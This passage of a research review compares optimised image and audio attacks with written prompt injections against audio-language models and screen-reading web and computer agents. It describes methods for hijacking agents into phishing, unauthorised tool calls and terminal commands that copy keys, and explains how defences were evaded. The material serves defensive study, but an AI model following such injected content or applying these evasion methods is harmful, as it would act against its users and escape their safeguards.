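$$\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) = 20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i |\delta_i|}{\max_i |x_i|}.$$

If a recording peaks at 10,000, a change that peaks at 100 is at −40 decibels relative to the recording. Other papers cap the change to each sample at a fraction of the largest value the file can hold, or report the signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the recording's average power by the change's and so is positive in decibels when the recording is louder.

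A signal-to-noise ratio can understate how much an attack changes a recording. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) disguise their changes as the echo of a room and report a ratio of about 29 decibels for speech. They measure it against a version of the recording that already has an ordinary echo, so the figure doesn't count the change made by adding echo. They did not use masking because earlier work had shown that simple filters can remove changes hidden that way.

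### Speech recognition in 2018

Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text system, with full access to its weights. They took 100 recordings and chose ten wrong transcriptions at random for each. The attack made DeepSpeech output the exact chosen text every time. On average, the change to the recording peaked at −31 decibels. A better loss function lowered this to −38, but the resulting recordings worked reliably only when DeepSpeech used a simpler method of turning the network's output into text.

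The attack could even make DeepSpeech write 50 characters a second, at an average distortion of −18 decibels. That is the most the system can produce, so its output rate was the limit rather than the attacker's control. With 26 letters and a space to choose from, 50 characters a second is at most about 240 bits of output per second, a tiny fraction of the input bits.

So a 100% success rate is possible with sound. But DeepSpeech only transcribes speech, and it has no safety training or user instructions that could compete with the attacker's sound. The altered recordings also stopped working when Carlini and Wagner played them through a loudspeaker and recorded them again.

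### Jailbreaks of audio-language models

Models that answer questions about sound are a harder target. In *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues (2026) present *WhisperInject*, an attack that tries to make such a model give a full harmful answer to a recording in which a person hears only "How's the weather today?" The attack first finds a harmful answer that the model itself will write, then adjusts the recording to draw out that answer. They tested it on two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, two sizes of Gemma 3n, and Phi-4-Multimodal.

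They report average success of 60% to 78%, depending on which of three automatic judges scored the replies. These averages give equal weight to a set of 23 harmful requests and a harder set of 100. If every request counts equally, the strictest judge's average is about 51%. The judges' scores also differed widely on the harder set, where one put the attack's success on Phi-4-Multimodal at 34% and the other two put it at 73%.

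Much of the shortfall came from the first stage, before anything went into the weather recording. That stage found a sufficiently harmful answer for only 87% of the easier requests and 67% of the harder ones.

In *Sparse Tokens Suffice*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored one attack in two ways, which shows how much the goal matters. They used 50 harmful requests, each spoken in two voices, and allowed small changes to the sound. One score counts replies that don't open with a refusal, and the other counts replies that a judge model rates as carrying out the request. The table gives both scores as percentages.

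| Model | Harmful reply, no attack | No refusal, attacked | Harmful reply, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 0 | 100 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 1 | 100 | 65 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 49 | 100 | 71 |

By the looser score, attacks on sound match the 100% success rate that attacks on images reached in 2023. The score is looser because a model can avoid refusing and still give a vague or useless answer.

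### Prompt injection through sound

Chen and colleagues tested a different goal with their *AudioHijack* attack. A third party alters a recording that a user will later give to an assistant, without knowing what the user will ask. The researchers optimised each 15-second clip over 100 sample instructions and tested it on 100 others, using the models' normal sampling settings.

The attacks tried to make 13 models produce ten target sentences, which covered five kinds of misbehaviour: denying that the model can hear the audio, refusing the request, stating a falsehood, passing on a phishing link and adopting a false persona. Depending on the kind, the exact sentence appeared in 89% to 95% of replies on average, and judge models found the intended behaviour in 84% to 94%. Twelve of the 13 models averaged above 90% on both measures. The exception, SpeechGPT, showed the intended behaviour in only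 15% to 42% of replies. VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni did slightly better than the rest on falsehoods because they tended to write the false sentence and then correct it.

For the three models that can use tools, Chen and colleagues compared two targets. One was a correctly formatted tool call, and the other was a plain sentence that led the model to write the call. The table shows how often, in percent, the model carried out the unauthorised action.

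| Action | Target | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Formatted call | 99 | 92 | 96 |
| Web search | Plain sentence | 100 | 91 | 91 |
| File download | Formatted call | 100 | 83 | 95 |
| File download | Plain sentence | 86 | 78 | 89 |
| Read calendar, then send email | Plain sentence | 95 | 83 | 59 |

A formatted call worked as well as the plain sentence or better in five of the six comparisons, even though one wrong character can break it. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers have trained these models so heavily to write structured output that they produce it easily. Format errors were rare. The 59% came from a task with two steps, in which Voxtral-Mini often asked the user to confirm before it sent the email. On Voxtral-Mini, however, the success rate of tool calls fell faster than that of the other misbehaviours when the sampling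 became more random.

### Why the rates are below 100%

The image attacks that reached 100% success in 2023 had an easier task, since each image only had to make the model produce a short phrase in one known conversation. *WhisperInject* has to make the model give a whole harmful answer, and *AudioHijack* has to make it produce an exact sentence whatever the user asks.

Tight loudness limits seem to explain less. Dingeto and colleagues let each sample change by up to a fifth of the largest possible value, which is a loose limit. Raising it to three tenths and then to half changed the success rate on the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni from 87% to 65% and then 83%, so the extra room didn't help, though with 23 requests, each one counts for about four points. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, used a limit ten times tighter, and one reusable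 change to the sound still made Qwen2-Audio write a chosen short command in 73% to 93% of cases, depending on the command. Limits may matter more when the goal is subtle. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) reports that tighter limits barely weakened an attack that silences Qwen2-Audio, but did weaken attacks meant to work only on certain speakers or languages.

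Newer models refuse harmful spoken requests more reliably, as the first column of the table from Fang and colleagues shows, but this didn't make them harder to attack with gradients. Without an attack, Qwen3-Omni never complied, while LLaMA-Omni complied about half the time. Under attack, Qwen3-Omni gave more harmful replies than LLaMA-Omni.

None of this evidence suggests that sound is a weak channel for attack, but none of these studies compared sound with images directly. Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemma 3n accept both, so testing the same requests through an image and an audio clip on one of these models, with the same judge and similar compute, would show whether any difference remains.

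### Longer clips

On Voxtral-Mini, *AudioHijack* worked better when the attacker had a longer clip to alter. It induced each kind of misbehaviour at least 63% of the time with 7.5 seconds of audio and at least 75% of the time with 10 seconds. Chen and colleagues say this is because a longer clip leaves more room for changes, which fits Fort's view that an attacker who controls more of the input can control more of the output.

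But the number of bits probably isn't the limit. If Voxtral-Mini receives a vector every 80 milliseconds, as LFM2 does, a 7.5-second clip supplies more than 90 vectors. In Fort's experiments, one freely chosen vector could control a couple of dozen tokens, about as many as these target sentences contain. An attacker can't set the vectors freely through sound, but still seems to have many more than the attack needs. A longer clip may help mainly by making it easier to find a quiet perturbation that works.

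The other evidence on length is mixed. Carlini and Wagner also found longer recordings easier to attack, but they give a different reason. Silencing speech took less distortion than creating it, so an attacker can keep the useful sounds and silence the rest, and a longer recording has more sounds to choose from. Ziv and colleagues' attack did worse on one-second clips for two of its three commands and slightly better for the third.

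Attacks on sound also weaken as the rest of the recording gets longer. Chen and colleagues altered 15 seconds within longer recordings to try to make Gemma 3n deny that it could hear anything. Success fell from 97% in a one-minute recording to 58% in a ten-minute one. Altering 30 seconds brought it back to 89%. They think the surrounding audio competes for the model's attention. This competition may also explain why 2,000 tokens of unrelated text weakened Fort's attack.

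### Models that turn speech into tokens

Some audio models round speech to entries in a codebook, as Chameleon does with pictures. The rounding gave little protection against attacks when the codebook was large. GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio each have more than 16,300 audio tokens, and *AudioHijack* succeeded on them about as often as on models without a codebook. Chen and colleagues ran the model with the real rounding and used a smooth substitute only to compute the gradient, as Athalye and colleagues had recommended for images.

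SpeechGPT, the model that mostly resisted the attack, has only 1,000 audio tokens. Chen and colleagues attribute its resistance to this small codebook, which gives the attacker fewer options. But each of its tokens holds about 10 bits, compared with 14 for the larger codebooks, and that difference seems too small to explain such a large drop in attack success. The range of sounds each token covers may matter more. Tokens in a smaller codebook cover wider ranges, so a quiet change to the audio will more often leave the token unchanged.

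SpeechGPT's small codebook doesn't make it safe from attackers who don't need to keep their changes quiet. In *Audio Jailbreak Attacks*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2025) searched directly over its speech tokens, without gradients, and turned the result into sound. Averaged over six kinds of forbidden request, the attack succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 23% when they simply spoke the request. They had only ten questions of each kind, and a jailbreak can succeed with many different replies, whereas *AudioHijack* needs one particular sentence. Still, the small codebook that hinders quiet changes probably makes token search easier, since it has only 1,000 tokens and a text vocabulary has 50,000 or more.

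Codebooks can also be unstable. By altering speech slightly, Zhang, Mi and colleagues changed 99.88% of the tokens from one widely used speech tokenizer, while random noise of the same energy changed 56%. The altered recordings also raised the word error rates of seven speech recognisers not used in the attack from 2–4% to 20–64%. The attack garbles speech but doesn't plant a command. *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?* (2025) found that, even without an attacker, a small language model understood accented and noisy speech worse from tokens than from continuous vectors.

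Training helps here, as it did for image tokenizers. Zhang, Mi and colleagues trained a tokenizer on noisy speech and then on 2,000 attacked recordings. A small language model using its output scored 77.9 out of 100 at understanding attacked spoken commands, against 92.7 for clean ones. With StableToken, an earlier tokenizer built to withstand noise, the score fell from 96.7 to 35.0, and to 27.9 when the model received the rounded vectors. However, the new tokenizer was tested against the same attack it had been trained on, and that attack never used the tokenizer's gradients. An attacker with the tokenizer's weights would probably do better.

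## What the gap means for agents that look at screens and listen

A multimodal agent acts on what it sees or hears. It may shop in a browser by looking at screenshots, or send an email in response to a spoken request. Strangers control much of that input, including adverts, product photos and recordings.

The white-box results can be read in two ways for such agents. On one reading, any agent with a camera, a screen or a microphone will always be easier to attack through those inputs than through text. Pixels and sound samples will stay continuous, so someone who controls a few of them can search for an attack more easily than someone who can only write. On the other reading, we can infer little from the gap about agents in use, because the image attacks that worked nearly every time needed the model's weights, which Anthropic and OpenAI keep private for their main products. On this view,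 an attacker without the weights can also still put a sentence on a web page, where an agent that reads screenshots will see it.

### Altered product photos

*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tests an attack called WebMirage on an agent that shops or books for a user. The agent looks at a screenshot and picks one of the listings, and its software turns that choice into a click. The attacker controls one picture on the page, such as a product thumbnail or a tutor's profile photo, and wants the agent to pick the listing the picture belongs to.

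The attacker has the model's weights and the agent's code while making the picture. The attacker can't change the picture afterward and doesn't know the user's exact request or where on the page the picture will appear. The attacker may change each pixel value by at most 16/255.

Han and colleagues ran an agent called SeeAct on 1,710 tasks from 13 public websites, using each of five open models. They kept only tasks in which the agent had chosen a listing other than the attacker's when nobody attacked it, so every success means the attack changed the agent's decision. The attack succeeded 90.0% of the time on average, and from 86.4% to 92.5% depending on the model. In 86.9% of tasks the agent also completed the purchase or booking. The websites were real, but Han and colleagues swapped in the altered picture inside their own browser, so no website had resized or compressed it on upload.

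A written attack, tested on the same tasks and models, added an instruction to the listing's text that told the agent to abandon its task and click there. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which each attack made the agent click the listing. The last two rows are for agents running on a model called CogVLM in a mock shop.

| Agent | Tasks | Written instruction | Best earlier image attack | WebMirage |
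|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 1,710 | 6.2 | 16.7 | 90.0 |
| WebVoyager | 1,710 | 5.0 | 17.9 | 85.4 |
| Mock shop, page structure given as text | 540 | 9.6 | 18.4 | 96.2 |
| Mock shop, numbered marks on the screenshot | 540 | 4.8 | 16.6 | 95.8 |

The task and model are the same here, and the optimised image beat the written sentence by a wide margin. But each image went through hundreds of rounds of optimisation, while the sentence came from a fixed template that Han and colleagues had adapted from an attack on web forms. The comparison therefore shows that one crude sentence fails, though a better one might do much more.

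The earlier image attack used gradients and the same pixel limit as WebMirage but got less than a fifth of the clicks, so the quality of an attack matters a great deal. Much of WebMirage's improvement came from choosing a smaller target. An agent's reply contains reasoning and other text that its software discards, and WebMirage optimises only the part that decides the click. Across the four agents, this cut the average target from 88 tokens to 9.5 and raised the success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%. That fits Fort's view that a given amount of input can control only a limited amount of output. However, the search may instead have been easier, since the version with the longer target had not converged after 1,500 rounds.

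Success fell by 2 to 8 percentage points on page layouts that Han and colleagues had not used to make the pictures. It was lowest for home services, at 61% to 75%, where thumbnails are smaller and requests tend to depend on written details, such as a babysitter's experience. All five models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and LLaVA 1.5 dates from 2023.

### From target text to completed attack

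In September, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) set a more ambitious goal than making an agent click a listing. In *AgentHijack*, they tried to make agents that operate a whole computer open a terminal and run a harmful command, such as copying a private key or deleting a folder. The attack used a 700 × 500 pixel patch on a web page, about a sixth of a 1920 × 1080 screen, and could change each pixel value by up to about 32/255. The attackers had the weights and optimised each patch on the same model they attacked.

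Liu and colleagues tested five models on 120 cases each. They recorded whether the model wrote the target text, whether the agent's software accepted it as the intended action, and whether the harm happened on the machine. The table gives the percentages.

| Model | Wrote the target text | Software accepted the action | Attack completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2 | 66.7 | 55.8 |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
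| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8 | 43.3 | 14.2 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2 | 50.0 | 6.7 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| All | 84.5 | 47.0 | 20.3 |

UI-TARS wrote the target text every time but never completed the attack. A test that checked only the model's output, as most of the 2023 tests did, would have rated it the easiest of the five models to attack. Attacks also failed because Aguvis often wrote malformed commands and EvoCUA kept inspecting the page without acting. When an attack worked, the agent sometimes ran the command and then finished the user's task, so a user who checked only the final result might not have noticed the attack.

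The harmless tasks that Liu and colleagues gave the agents all required a terminal too. This probably helped the attacker, because the agents were about to open one anyway.

The patches also depended on their exact position. In one test, a patch produced the target text in 11 of 12 attempts at the position where Liu and colleagues had trained it, and in none of 96 attempts at eight other positions nearby. The patch seems to have failed there because it was trained for a single position. Han and colleagues optimised their pictures over many positions, and in a test on retail pages success fell only from 96.8% to 85.6% when the picture moved to three other slots. But their pictures had to produce only a short label. When Bailey and colleagues let a patch appear anywhere in the image, it never produced their email command. So it remains unclear whether one patch can produce a long command wherever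 it appears.

### Written notices that need no gradient

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tests an attacker with no access to the model's weights or gradients. The attacker shows the agent a pop-up with an ordinary message, such as a notice that the session has expired, and a button that leads to a fake sign-in page, a page that asks for permissions, or a file download. The attack succeeds if the agent types into the sign-in form, grants the permission or downloads the file.

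The agents used Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model. One saw only screenshots, and the other also received a list of the page's clickable elements. Each ran on 180 pages, three times per page. Without a defence, the pop-ups succeeded 92.0% of the time against the screenshot-only agent and 89.3% of the time against the other.

Zhang and colleagues then added ten published defences to the screenshot agent and eleven to the agent with the element list. Averaged over the defences, the unchanged pop-ups still worked about 78% and 81% of the time, respectively. When a language model could rewrite each pop-up using the defence's feedback, with at most ten tries per page, the averages rose to about 92% for both agents. The largest increase was against SnapGuard, which flags suspicious screenshots, where success rose from 15.9% to 80.6% on the agent with the element list. SnapGuard's protection had mostly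 come from a check on how complex the picture was.

These rates aren't comparable with WebMirage's 90.0%, because the models, tasks and goals differ. The pop-up attacker also controls a whole overlay and the page behind its button, while the WebMirage attacker controls one thumbnail. But the pop-ups weaken the conclusion that written attacks hardly work on web agents. Zhang and colleagues found that several defences cut the success rate of older pop-ups, which openly state the malicious task, to nearly zero. The new ones look like requests that a user would want the agent to handle. Testing whether optimising pixels gives the attacker any extra advantage would require running the disguised pop-ups and the optimised images against the same agent with the same goal.

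In both kinds of agent, the pop-up's words reach the model only through the screenshot, so this counts as an attack through images. The model reads the words correctly and follows them. Training the encoder to resist small pixel changes should do little to stop the attack, because a robust encoder still has to read text on the screen.

### What developers report

Anthropic publishes more figures than most developers on how often injections succeed. It groups them by the agent's task, and the contents list of one system card has headings for coding, computer use and browser use. This grouping makes it hard to separate the results for images from those for text.

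According to VentureBeat, no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the agent operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. This difference may have nothing to do with images being continuous input, because the two tests set different tasks and an agent that operates a screen also reads words from it.

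If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the success rate would reach 86% after ten attempts. The actual rate rose more slowly over 200 attempts, so the attacker seems to have failed on every attempt for about a fifth of the test cases.

Later models did much better. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that single attacks in computer use succeeded 0.43% of the time with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 17.8% with Opus 4.6. In browser tests without safeguards, it reports one success in 148 with Mythos Preview and a rate of 80.41% with Opus 4.6. The Decoder reports from Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, though the true rate could still be as high as about 2%.

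The figures also depend heavily on the test. An Anthropic page on the earlier Opus 4.5 gives an attack success rate in browser use of 8.0% without safeguards and 1.4% with the newest safeguards, against an attacker who adapts over 100 attempts per environment. The 80.41% for Opus 4.6 is more likely due to a harder test or a different way of counting than to the model being ten times worse than its predecessor.

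TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a low failure rate in OpenAI's tests when attacks come directly through the chat, and higher rates when they arrive through tools and outside content. This comparison is between trusted and untrusted sources, and either can carry text or images. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reports OpenAI's view that such attacks may never be fully solved. That view covers prompt injection in general, so it doesn't support the idea that images are the lasting weak point.

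Anthropic's newer agents still look at pixels, but the attacks in its tests went from succeeding often to almost never succeeding. This is good evidence that reading a screen need not remain a weakness against the kind of attackers Anthropic tested. It is much weaker evidence that the same holds against attackers who can compute gradients through the model.

### Who has the weights

Access to a model's weights matters more for attacks on images than for attacks on text, because an image made to attack one model seldom works on an unrelated one. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) suggests why, using the example of two networks that give the same output for every input. The first turns the input into a vector of $H$ numbers and multiplies it by a list of weights $w$. The second does the same calculation with the vector and the weights both rotated in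 the same way.

An attacker who changes the input changes both outputs equally. Suppose instead that the attacker adds $\delta$ to the internal vector. The first output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot Q\delta$, where $Q$ is the rotation. If $\delta$ is the best change of its size for the first network and the rotation is random, the effect on the second has an average size of only about

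$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

times the effect on the first. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, that is 1.2%, and half the time the change goes in the wrong direction.

Gupta and colleagues argue that vision-language models share words as input, while an image acts more like a direct change to a model's internal vectors. In their tests, text suffixes optimised on two models worked up to 100% of the time on some other models and never on others. Image attacks carried over only between models that arranged their image vectors similarly. The analogy between images and internal changes isn't exact, because pixels are input too, and altered photos do carry over between ordinary image classifiers.

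WebMirage's results fit this account. Its pictures worked 81% to 94% of the time on close relatives of the model used to make them, such as a newer version or a fine-tuned variant, but only 4.5% to 23.8% of the time on models from other families. The pictures still made the attacker's action more likely on those models, but usually not by enough for the attack to succeed.

A company that fine-tunes an open model and keeps the result private may therefore have little protection, since an attacker can make the picture using the public original. A developer that trains its own model and encoder from scratch is much better protected while the weights stay secret. The pop-ups, however, can work without access to the target's weights. Zhang and colleagues optimised pages against Qwen3-VL-8B and tested them unchanged on two other models, Gemma 4 12B and Muse Glimmer 30B. The pages succeeded 84%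 to 95% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of agent.

### What an optimised signal adds to a sentence

For an attacker who has the weights, optimisation can still be useful because it hides the attack. A user may wonder about a strange notice on the screen, but a slightly noisy product photo attracts no attention. Software can miss it too. When Han and colleagues tested WebSentinel, a defence that looks for injected instructions in a page's text, WebMirage's average success rate fell only from 91.9% to 86.5%, because the picture contains no instruction for the defence to find. The pop-ups also got past most detectors, though, so attackers don't always need gradients to evade software.

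Concealment probably matters more for sound. Anyone in the room can hear a spoken command to forward an email, whereas *AudioHijack* disguised its changes as room echo. That attack also required the model's weights. Carlini and Wagner's altered recordings stopped working when played through a loudspeaker, so a file that a user uploads is an easier route than a microphone. If nobody is watching an agent's screen or listening to its calls, an attacker has less reason to hide a command, and a plain sentence becomes more attractive.

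An optimised signal may also get a model to do things it was trained to refuse when asked in words, as Ma and colleagues' audio jailbreaks did. An injection has to overcome this kind of training only if the model has learned to ignore instructions from strangers. As developers get better at training models to do this, written injections should fail more often, and optimised images will be more useful to attackers who can make them.

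### Limits on what an agent may do

An agent without a terminal could not have run any of the commands in *AgentHijack*, whether the instruction came as a patch or as a sentence. Limits on actions apply to every input channel, so they make the difference between images and text less important. Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, checks on opening a terminal, copying files, changing settings and stopping services, together with extra confirmation from the user or a sandbox, an isolated environment where commands can do little damage. The step from text to action can also block an attack, as it did with UI-TARS, but that happened through mis-clicks and not by design.

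Such limits help less when the agent needs to be able to take the harmful action to do its job. WebMirage, for example, makes a shopping agent choose the wrong listing. WebGuard, a defence that judges the risk of each action before the agent carries it out, left the attack's success rate unchanged at 91.9%. A spending cap would limit the loss, and a user who had to approve each purchase might spot the wrong product, but the user would then be doing part of the agent's work.

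Zhang and colleagues tested DeAction, a guard that checks each of an agent's actions against the user's request. The adapted pop-ups still succeeded 74.1% of the time on the agent with the element list, but only 43.3% of the time when the goal was to get a permission granted, which seldom has anything to do with the user's task. On harmless pages, some with an ordinary cookie banner, the guard raised an alarm in 43 of 60 runs.

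Han and colleagues tried a different limit, replacing the simple labels that the agent uses for listings with random codes that change at every step. An attacker can't design a fixed picture to make the model write a code that isn't known in advance, and on retail tasks the attack's success rate fell from 93.8% to 11.7%. But the agents also did much worse with the codes when there was no attack, and the share of tasks they got right fell from 100% to 15.9%. Training a model to use such codes might raise that share, though Han and colleagues leave open whether the defense would still work afterward.
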